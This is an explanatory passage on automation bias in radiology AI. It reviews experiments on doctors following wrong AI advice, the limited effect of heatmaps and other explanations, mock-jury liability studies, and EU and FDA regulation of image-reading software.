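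The first session had no AI. In the other three, a fictitious AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and the experimenter read the result aloud. The AI was wrong on 12 X-rays, missing four cancers and raising eight false alarms. In one session, the researchers said they would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in another they said they would delete it. In the last session, the result stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on X-rays labelled "abnormal".

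One radiologist suspected that the study was about his or her own behaviour, so the researchers analysed only the other five.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

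The first row shows how readers judged these same X-rays without AI. They found almost all of the four cancers then, but missed up to a third of them when the AI wrongly labelled them normal. Assuming that wrong advice never led a reader to correct a mistake, the over-reliance rate was about 31% for missed cancers and 71% for false alarms when the AI result was kept on file and no box was shown. When the AI was right, readers were more accurate than they had been alone.

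False alarms made these readers more likely to order tests, unlike the readers in Nottingham, perhaps partly because they received a plain verdict of "abnormal" instead of marks with scores. The researchers had also told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, which would make most radiologists cautious about dismissing a warning.

Neither remedy came close to removing the harm. Deleting the result reduced unnecessary CT scans from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03), but the fall in missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13). With the box, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), but the fall in unnecessary scans could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

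Even the significant differences are fragile because they rest on so few readings. Five radiologists each read four missed cancers per session, making 20 readings, and the benefit of the box was two or three readings. The benefit of deleting the result was about two readings out of 40.

Every reader also used the boxes last, so practice could explain their apparent benefit. It is unclear how the boxes would help readers find cancers the AI missed, because the AI had called those X-rays normal and left them unmarked. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved readers effort, which left them more attention for the unmarked ones. That is possible, but the study did not measure attention.

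The effect of keeping the AI's result is easier to explain. A radiologist who overrules the AI may worry that a lawyer could later use the record. Other researchers have studied this concern with mock juries. The readers in this experiment faced no such risk, so it may understate how much a permanent record affects doctors at work.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that wrong advice probably has a larger effect in practice than in their experiment, because they gave wrong advice on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly. Their reasoning fits the four cancers, which readers working alone almost never missed, but not the false alarms, where readers working alone sent half of the patients for a scan.

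### How doctors can rely on AI both too much and too little

Doctors in Gaube's and Bernstein's studies often followed wrong advice, while radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight. The same doctor can do both. For example, a hypothetical radiologist might give the AI's evidence 26% of its proper weight when looking for a condition that affects 10% of patients. If the AI shows a 90% chance of the condition in two patients, the radiologist would raise an initial estimate of 45% to 72% for one patient, but an initial estimate of 5% to only 14% for the other.

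The radiologist has probably over-relied on the AI if it is wrong about the patient at 72%, and probably under-relied on it if it is right about the patient at 14%. The radiologist gave the AI the same weight both times, but how sure they had been beforehand differed. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

Doctors can also ignore correct advice when the AI makes no errors. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency doctors checked X-rays for air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, then saw an AI result that was always correct. In subtle cases that they had first missed, the alert led them to order a CT scan about two-thirds of the time. In the other third, doctors may have accepted the diagnosis without wanting a scan, so that figure is not exactly an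 under-reliance rate. But it suggests that a correct alert often doesn't change what a doctor does. The experiment could not measure over-reliance, because the doctors never saw a wrong result.

Training also makes a difference. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), doctors who were not radiologists depended more on the AI and were more vulnerable to its mistakes. Across all the doctors, accuracy on X-rays that the AI got wrong was low, but it was about as low without AI. This suggests that those X-rays were hard and that wrong advice did little additional harm on average. Among radiologists, it is harder to predict who will benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted the effect of AI.

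The format of the advice and of the doctors' responses probably mattered too. Gaube's doctors saw a diagnosis and had to say whether they agreed with it, and if they rejected it they had to supply another. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability and entered their own. Accepting a complete answer is easier than working out how far a probability should move an estimate, so Gaube's format may encourage over-reliance and Agarwal's under-reliance. No published experiment appears to have compared the two formats on the same X-rays with the same doctors.

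Totals from ordinary clinical use also cannot distinguish following wrong advice from ignoring right advice. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays in a clinical setting, found that AI alone identified 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who were using it. The radiologists must not have accepted many of the AI's findings, but the ratio does not show how many of those findings were real.

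## Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

Doctors might reject more wrong advice if they could see what it was based on. Some AI tools therefore show an explanation with their advice, usually a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If a tool reported COVID-19 but its heatmap highlighted the letter in the corner of the X-ray instead of the lungs, the doctor would have a good reason to ignore the result.

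The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of their software as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a study of lung nodules on CT, was likewise based on the expectation that radiologists judge advice better when they can see the reasoning behind it.

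### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

A heatmap of this kind is called a saliency map, and Grad-CAM is a common way to make one. It works on convolutional neural networks, which analyse an image in layers. A late layer produces many small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the score for cancer.
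2. For each grid, calculate how much that score would change if the grid's values rose slightly. The average over the grid is its weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the results together.
4. Set negative totals to zero, which leaves only the areas that raised the score.
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

For any one place in the image,

heat = the larger of 0 and (weight 1 × pattern 1 + weight 2 × pattern 2 + …).

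Suppose a network has learned only two patterns, spiky edges (weight 0.5) and smooth fat (weight −0.2). A place that scores 4 for spiky edges and 1 for fat gets a heat of 1.8, so it is brightly coloured. A place that scores 0 for spiky edges and 3 for fat gets −0.6, which is changed to zero, so it has no colour.

The result shows where the evidence came from but not what the software made of it. A heatmap can therefore expose a result based on the wrong part of the image. It is much less use when the software looked at the right spot and drew the wrong conclusion, because the colour then covers exactly the place a radiologist would want to examine. If the software overlooked a tumour, there may be no colour near it at all. (The overlay in San Diego was different, because its colours were the software's actual output and not an explanation of it.)

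An explanation could also do harm. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this might happen. A heatmap may draw a radiologist's attention to a place the software wrongly picked out, and away from the place that matters. A sophisticated explanation may make advice seem sound to someone who has not checked it.

### A large improvement in Milan

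The best result for heatmaps comes from an experiment that Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan published in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first session, with the AI's recommended category in the second, and with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap in the third.

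The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, an error small enough to be believable, without telling the radiologists. For half of these wrong recommendations, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding, and for the other half, the radiologist read the mammogram first and could revise the decision after seeing the advice.

| When the radiologist saw the wrong advice | Followed it without a heatmap | Followed it with a heatmap |
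|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Pesapane's team calls the first kind of error automation bias and the second anchoring-related revision bias. The second row counts correct first readings that the radiologist changed to match the wrong advice. This is close to an over-reliance rate, except that the denominator also seems to include first readings that were already wrong. If 86% of first readings were right, as they were on the mammograms with unaltered advice, the over-reliance rate was about 39% without heatmaps and 20% with them.

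The main problem is that all the radiologists saw the heatmaps last. By then they had read every mammogram twice and had spent a whole session with an AI that was wrong almost a third of the time, which might have made them more sceptical even without heatmaps. If so, they should also have rejected more of the right advice. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, their accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. Checking this would also require their accuracy with AI but no heatmaps, which AuntMinnieEurope does not report.

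The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The counts in the first row give an odds ratio of

(32 ÷ 148) ÷ (65 ÷ 115) = 0.38,

but the team's statistical model put it at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). For the second row, the counts give 0.41 and the model 0.61. An odds ratio of 0.56 would bring the first figure down from 36% to about 24%, not 18%.

AuntMinnieEurope does not explain the gap. Adjusting for differences between radiologists or mammograms is probably not the reason, because it usually moves an odds ratio further from 1. On a logarithmic scale, the confidence interval is only about half as wide as the 360 readings in the first row would give, so the model may have used many more readings. Some of these may have come with correct advice, which could have diluted the effect. In any case, no adjustment could separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of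 order, because every reading with a heatmap was also a third reading.

The planted errors may have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. The researchers altered the recommended category, but the heatmaps came from real software. If they did not change the heatmaps to match, a radiologist might have seen a reassuring category beside a bright patch over a tumour, and the contradiction would have been a warning. In a real software error, the category and the heatmap are more likely to agree because they come from the same calculation.

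The two least experienced radiologists benefited most from heatmaps. They followed 41.7% of the wrong advice they saw first without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps and about 17% with them. With only two people in each group, these differences may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

### Heatmaps that should have looked wrong

In a larger experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heatmaps that clinicians had good reason to distrust. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states and gave them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term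 lung disease) was a cause.

The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. Three of the six predictions came from ordinary models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Another linked heart failure to being overweight, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw the heatmaps.

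| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The changes are relative to clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss in accuracy with biased models came from clinicians diagnosing diseases their patients did not have. Jabbour said her team made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice.

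With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They could therefore have recovered more than half of the loss, but even that would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The heatmaps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they specifically helped clinicians recognise bad advice.

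Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. Most hospital doctors have less practice with X-rays than radiologists do. The Hospitalist lists this among the study's limitations, along with its online survey format and fairly young participants.

The biases may also have seemed reasonable, because old people get pneumonia more often and excess weight raises the risk of heart failure. A doctor who realised that the software was responding to the patient's age might have thought this sensible and counted the age twice, as in the earlier example of the breathless patient.

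### Boxes, arrows and similar cases

Drew Prinster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation other than heatmaps, as described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). They asked 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

A local explanation drew a box around the part of the image that mattered most. A global explanation showed images from earlier cases that resembled the patient's. This use of "global" is unusual, because *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* uses it for explanations of how a system makes diagnoses in general and "local" for the reasons behind a particular diagnosis.

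| AI advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes made doctors more accurate when the advice was right, but neither kind of explanation protected them when the advice was wrong. The small difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Every doctor received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

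The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly a doctor agreed or disagreed with the advice. Boxes increased simple trust, even when the advice was wrong. Doctors spent less time looking at advice that came with a box, and they did not spend noticeably longer on wrong advice than on right advice. Radiologists did rate wrong advice as much less useful than right advice, while the other doctors saw a smaller difference. This may mean that some radiologists sensed a problem with the wrong advice.

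Boxes can still be useful. Taken at face value, the differences in the table suggest that boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI is right and lower it by 2.5 points when the AI is wrong. They would therefore reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Boxes reduced under-reliance on the AI, but they did not help doctors reject bad advice.

Gaube and colleagues found a similar benefit in a 2023 experiment that followed up their comparison of advice from an AI and a colleague. They gave 223 doctors advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with arrows pointing to the abnormality. Arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7 points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They may have had little room to improve because they already did so well without arrows. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed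 to help radiologists considerably.

All the advice in that experiment was correct, so doctors who agreed with it got the diagnosis right. Anything that made doctors more likely to agree would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them understand the X-ray. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because errors among so few X-rays might have led doctors to dismiss the adviser altogether. They expected that the doctors would have followed wrong advice too.

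### Why the results differ

Other research is just as divided. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight. It also doesn't show whether explanations helped doctors reject wrong advice, because explanations can improve overall performance by helping doctors accept right advice.

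The order of the sessions is the simplest explanation for why Milan's result was much better than the others. The experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues is the closest comparison, because it also asked radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to mammograms and included wrong suggestions, most of them off by one category. But it gave heatmaps to only some radiologists, so practice could not explain any improvement. The errors of radiologists with heatmaps did not differ significantly from those of radiologists without them.

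That result is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment split 92 radiologists into seven groups, about 13 in each if the groups were equal, and three of the groups tested explanations. The comparison also covered all the readings, most of which came with correct advice, so it could have missed a benefit on the readings with wrong advice. Finally, a radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand to imitate software.

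How radiologists used those heatmaps may matter more. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where one was available, most often before they looked at the AI's suggestion. Those who opened it first were using it as further advice about where to look, rather than to check the AI's reasoning, because they didn't yet know its conclusion. Radiologists could also open a chart of the case features behind each suggestion, such as the shape and margin of a mass, but they kept it open for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

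Expertise might explain part of the disagreement. Pesapane's readers were breast radiologists who could compare a coloured patch with the tissue under it, while most of Jabbour's participants were not trained to read images at that level. But expertise can't explain all of it, since well over half of the doctors in Prinster's experiment were radiologists.

The tasks also differed. In Milan, the radiologist had to decide how suspicious a finding was, and a heatmap could be directly relevant to that decision. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to weigh an X-ray against symptoms, laboratory results and an examination, so a strange heatmap was only one of many clues. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, suggests that the type of explanation should match the type of error. One of the explanations it tested let radiologists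 check individual lesions but did not help them judge how the software had combined its findings into a stage.

A doctor probably needs a visible mismatch between explanation and image to catch a mistake this way, but Jabbour's results show that a mismatch is not enough. The doctor also has to notice it, know what it means and take the time to act on it. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists who chose the right category despite a wrong suggestion spent 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds overall. Explanations that speed up agreement, as Prinster's boxes did, may take away some of that time.

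This is also a reason not to judge explanations by how much doctors like them. Four of the seven medical imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust, but patients are no safer from wrong advice if clinicians' trust rises equally for right and wrong advice.

### Reading the image before seeing the advice

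Another possible safeguard is to have doctors read the image before they see the advice, as Pesapane tells trainees to do. His team also recommends that radiologists learn the common ways AI fails and discuss cases where they disagreed with it.

The Milan results give little support to having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the AI's advice. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed wrong advice 36.1% of the time when they saw it before deciding and 33.9% of the time when they had already read the mammogram. With 180 readings in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 12 points in favour of reading first to 8 points against. Reading first may protect even less than these figures suggest, because the 36.1% probably includes some radiologists who would have chosen the same wrong category on their own, whereas the 33.9% includes only correct readings that radiologists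 abandoned.

Prinster's experiment supports the same conclusion. The doctors looked at each X-ray first and opened the AI's advice only when they were ready, yet when the advice was wrong, they got about three-quarters of the diagnoses wrong. They didn't have to record a diagnosis before opening the advice, which might have made their initial diagnosis easier to abandon. They would also have made some of these errors without the AI.

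Results from computer-aided detection (CAD) are more encouraging when readers search the image before seeing the software's marks. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists who could see the marks from the start read faster but found a smaller share of cancers than radiologists without CAD. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, participants who searched first missed fewer cancers but also ignored more of the correct cues.

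These findings may be compatible, because reading the image before seeing the software's output can help in two ways. It makes the radiologist search the whole image, which matters most when the software has missed something. It also gives the radiologist an opinion to defend, which should help when the software has found the right spot but assessed it wrongly. The CAD experiments mainly tested searching, and a first reading seems to help with that. The wrong recommendations in Pesapane's study were errors of judgement, and forming an opinion first apparently did little to help radiologists reject them.

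A hospital that wants to guard against missed cancers could therefore reasonably hide the AI's advice until the radiologist has searched the image. Radiologists may still change their minds after seeing the advice.

A stricter rule could prevent one of the two kinds of harmful change. If advice could add a recall but never cancel one, as in the original instructions for CAD, a radiologist who had decided to investigate a tumour could not then dismiss it just because the software had missed it. The German safety net was similar in that it issued an alert only after a radiologist had cleared an examination. However, under this rule the software could no longer spare a healthy woman a recall that the radiologist had already decided on, and its advice could still lead radiologists to recall women they had correctly cleared.

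## What a wrong recommendation costs the patient, and who answers for it

When a radiologist misses a breast cancer, the woman returns to routine screening, and in England her next appointment may be three years away. The tumour may grow until that screen, or until symptoms lead to a diagnosis between screens, which is called an interval cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about half of the interval cancers were larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced. Some of these cancers would not have been visible at the earlier screen.

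A false alarm does less harm to each patient but affects many more people. In the double-reading study described earlier, four in five recalls were false alarms. Some recalled women have a needle biopsy before they learn they are healthy. The FDA notes that doctors often cannot tell without a biopsy whether a software result on a screening mammogram is correct, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, says the results of unnecessary follow-up include anxiety, discomfort and higher healthcare costs, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

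With COVID-19, the harm from a wrong AI finding depended largely on how quickly a PCR result arrived. If it came the next day, a patient wrongly flagged with pneumonia might be isolated needlessly for a day, and one whose pneumonia was missed could infect others in that time. If no test was available, the mistake could go uncorrected for much longer. Some doctors in San Diego said the software had prompted them to order tests, so if it missed a pneumonia, doctors might not order one.

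None of the COVID-19 studies described earlier followed patients to see how a wrong result affected them. A German hospital's data on ordinary pneumonia give some idea of how many people false alarms might affect. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, software flagged pneumonia on 28% of 1,506 chest X-rays. Two chest radiologists who knew the software's findings reread the X-rays where it disagreed with the original report. They rejected 256 of its pneumonia findings, about three in five, and diagnosed 13 pneumonias that it had missed.

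If a hospital had isolated every patient the software flagged during an outbreak, most of those isolated would not have had pneumonia, in the radiologists' judgment. Dense breast tissue in younger patients and congested blood vessels caused some of the false findings. The pneumonias that the software missed were often at an early stage or hidden behind the heart. However, the radiologists' judgment was the only standard used to check the software, so some of the 256 patients may have had pneumonia after all.

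### An illustration with 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening, 60 have cancer, and the software misses 10 of the cancers. At the rates in the Nottingham experiment, readers would find about 7 of those 10 without AI (71%) but only about 4 with it (39%).

| The 10 cancers that the software misses | Reader without AI | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Missed | 2.9 | 6.1 |

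About three women with cancer go undiagnosed because the software does not flag their cancers. To offset this, readers with AI would have to find 3.2 more of the other 50 cancers, a rise in sensitivity of 6.4 percentage points among those 50 (3.2 ÷ 50).

The 71% and 39% come from a small test set and are not screening rates. The true loss in a screening programme could be much smaller.

The break-even point also depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it misses *m* of the 60, then

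rise needed on the other cancers, in percentage points = 32 × *m* ÷ (60 − *m*).

| Cancers the software misses | Extra cancers readers miss | Rise needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 6.4 | 16.0 points |

If the software misses twice as many cancers, readers' detection rate for the cancers it does flag must rise by more than twice as much to compensate, because readers miss more cancers overall and have fewer flagged ones on which to make up the loss.

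Current software probably helps doctors find more cancers than it causes them to miss. *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, a guide from the American patient education group DenseBreast-info, puts the average gain at 1.0 to 1.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, which would be 10 to 14 among these 10,000 women. That figure should already account for cancers missed because of wrong advice, if the studies behind it counted every cancer found with and without AI.

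But the software helps some women and harms others. In the example, about three women have cancers that are missed with the software but that their radiologist would have found without it, and the better overall result does not help them.

### Why it is hard to blame the advice

None of the clinical studies described so far traces an injury to a particular piece of AI advice. This is only weak evidence that the advice is harmless, because such an injury would be very hard to identify.

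In the example, the software and the reader both miss the same 6.1 cancers. Readers without AI would have missed 2.9 of these, so the advice caused the other 3.2 misses, or 52%. Even someone who knew these rates exactly could not tell which women the advice had harmed. Civil courts generally ask whether something more likely than not caused an injury. A woman who blamed the software would barely meet that standard at 52%, and that figure comes from a tiny experiment.

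A record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice would help show whether the advice led to a mistake. If the radiologist had planned to recall the woman and changed the decision after the software found nothing, the advice is the most likely cause. Hospitals that show the advice from the start have no such record. The radiologist also makes the final decision, so a hospital may record the mistake as an ordinary human error.

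The number of public court cases about AI advice is also a poor measure of how many patients it has harmed. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, and those that reach court can take years.

AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Patients had severe outcomes in 64.2% of the radiology cases, and the average payment in recent cases was about $344,000. These figures cover radiology in general and do not show how often AI was involved, but they help explain why a radiologist might worry about overruling AI advice.

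### Whom mock jurors blamed

Michael Bernstein's team, which had planted errors in AI results on chest X-rays, tested that worry in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

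| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each story. In the brain bleed case, a correct AI flag raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by 17 percentage points (p = 0.01). When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell by six percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.33), so the AI's miss did not clearly protect the radiologist.

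In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that jurors think of AI as "magic". The jurors may also have reasoned, more sensibly, that missing a bleed is less excusable when the AI has specifically warned of it. Learning that half of the warnings are false makes dismissing one look more reasonable, which would explain why this information helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, though it made much less difference in the cancer case.

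The 1% error rate may have impressed jurors more than it should have. It is the share of the software's negative results that are wrong, which is always low when the disease is rare. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, software that calls every scan normal is wrong in only 1% of its negative results, even though it misses every bleed. A lawyer who quoted only that figure could make useless software sound excellent and the bleed seem harder to see than it was.

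### Reading the scan twice

The same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the case it used, a 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

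The abstract *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports how 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had used AI to read a scan. Among jurors told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

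Penn State says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these numbers is 41%. The difference is still large. The 52.9% who sided with the patient after two readings is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so reading twice may have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

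The reason is unclear because the radiologist who read the scan twice had both formed an independent opinion and done more work. Jurors might have been just as forgiving of a radiologist who read it twice after seeing the AI's result.

Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's advice can protect doctors in court, but it will not necessarily protect patients. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had read the mammogram first followed wrong advice almost as often as those who had not. In the mock trial, the radiologist still missed the bleed on the second reading, so the patient was no better off. Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

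### How blame could encourage false alarms

A radiologist who thinks an AI flag is wrong can dismiss it and spare a healthy patient further tests. But if the flag was right, jurors may blame the radiologist more than if there had been no AI. Ordering the test usually carries less legal risk, because an unnecessary scan rarely does as much damage as a missed bleed. Baird told Penn State that these pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients and everyone who pays for healthcare bear the cost.

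In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. If fear of blame had made them recall all the women concerned, and only 2% of those women had cancer, as assumed earlier, they would have sent 1,133 women without cancer for tests.

The same pressure would also make doctors accept more correct flags, which could reduce under-reliance. It would do little about cancers that the software misses, because jurors neither clearly punished nor clearly excused a radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the abnormality.

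An earlier experiment suggests something similar about treatment decisions. Researchers asked 2,000 American adults about doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

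The way mock jurors judge radiologists could plausibly affect how real radiologists respond to false alarms, but this is unproven. The mock jurors read a short story and answered a question, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. Bernstein's jury experiments did not ask people to judge a radiologist who had followed a false alarm, and they did not measure what radiologists do when they fear a lawsuit. His team's chest X-ray experiment came closer to measuring that, but promising to delete the AI's result only slightly reduced unnecessary CT scans.

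### The European duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency termed "automation bias" in the article. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

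These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date.

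Older articles often give August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Omnibus also set a date of 2 December 2027, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The 2028 date applies to a mammography tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

Under Article 111, software already on the market when the new duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The rules could also change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, describes a separate European Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for this software. The medical device rules already require software to meet safety and performance standards,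 so it remains regulated during the delay.

Article 14 also requires less than the experiments suggest is necessary. Overseers must be able to be aware of automation bias, but the article does not limit how often they may follow wrong advice or require the manufacturer to measure how often they do. A warning in the instructions would help with awareness, but it might do little for a radiologist looking at a mammogram on which the software has marked nothing, because nothing on the screen shows that this case needs extra care.

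### Why the FDA still reviews image-reading software

American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains in discussing the FDA's January 2026 guidance. The manufacturer of a mammography tool therefore cannot avoid regulation by adding a heatmap or explaining how the tool reaches a result.

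Most such tools reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. In a petition filed on its behalf that October, Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, asked the agency to exempt several types of these devices from the process under certain conditions. They included software that detects or assesses possible disease on an image, and software that sorts images by urgency.

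The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. More than 45 people and organisations had commented, and most opposed it, according to Carey. According to the petition, a company with one cleared product had shown it could develop others safely. The FDA replied that experience with one device does not prove competence with the next. It had reviewed all the clearances from several years for one type of detection software and found that it had put every application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product.

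The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because the patient's true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a mistake. The Nottingham results support the FDA, because even experienced readers often failed to notice that the software had missed a cancer.

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency also rejected relying on manufacturers' own monitoring after a product goes on sale. It did point out that manufacturers can make updates easier by submitting a plan of the changes they expect to make, which the FDA can review with the device.

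The doctor remains responsible for a diagnosis even when the FDA has reviewed the software. Under the regulation for software that assesses possible cancers, reproduced by FindLaw, the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and patient management. The FDA decides whether a company may sell the software, while malpractice law, which is mainly state law, governs whether a radiologist was negligent in using it.

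Newer tools write part of the radiologist's report, which could make that responsibility harder to exercise. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but the agency intends to follow it with formal guidance. Earlier that year, two products that draft findings from chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit the companies to sell the products. A radiologist using such a tool would have to check the draft for missing findings as well as wrong ones.
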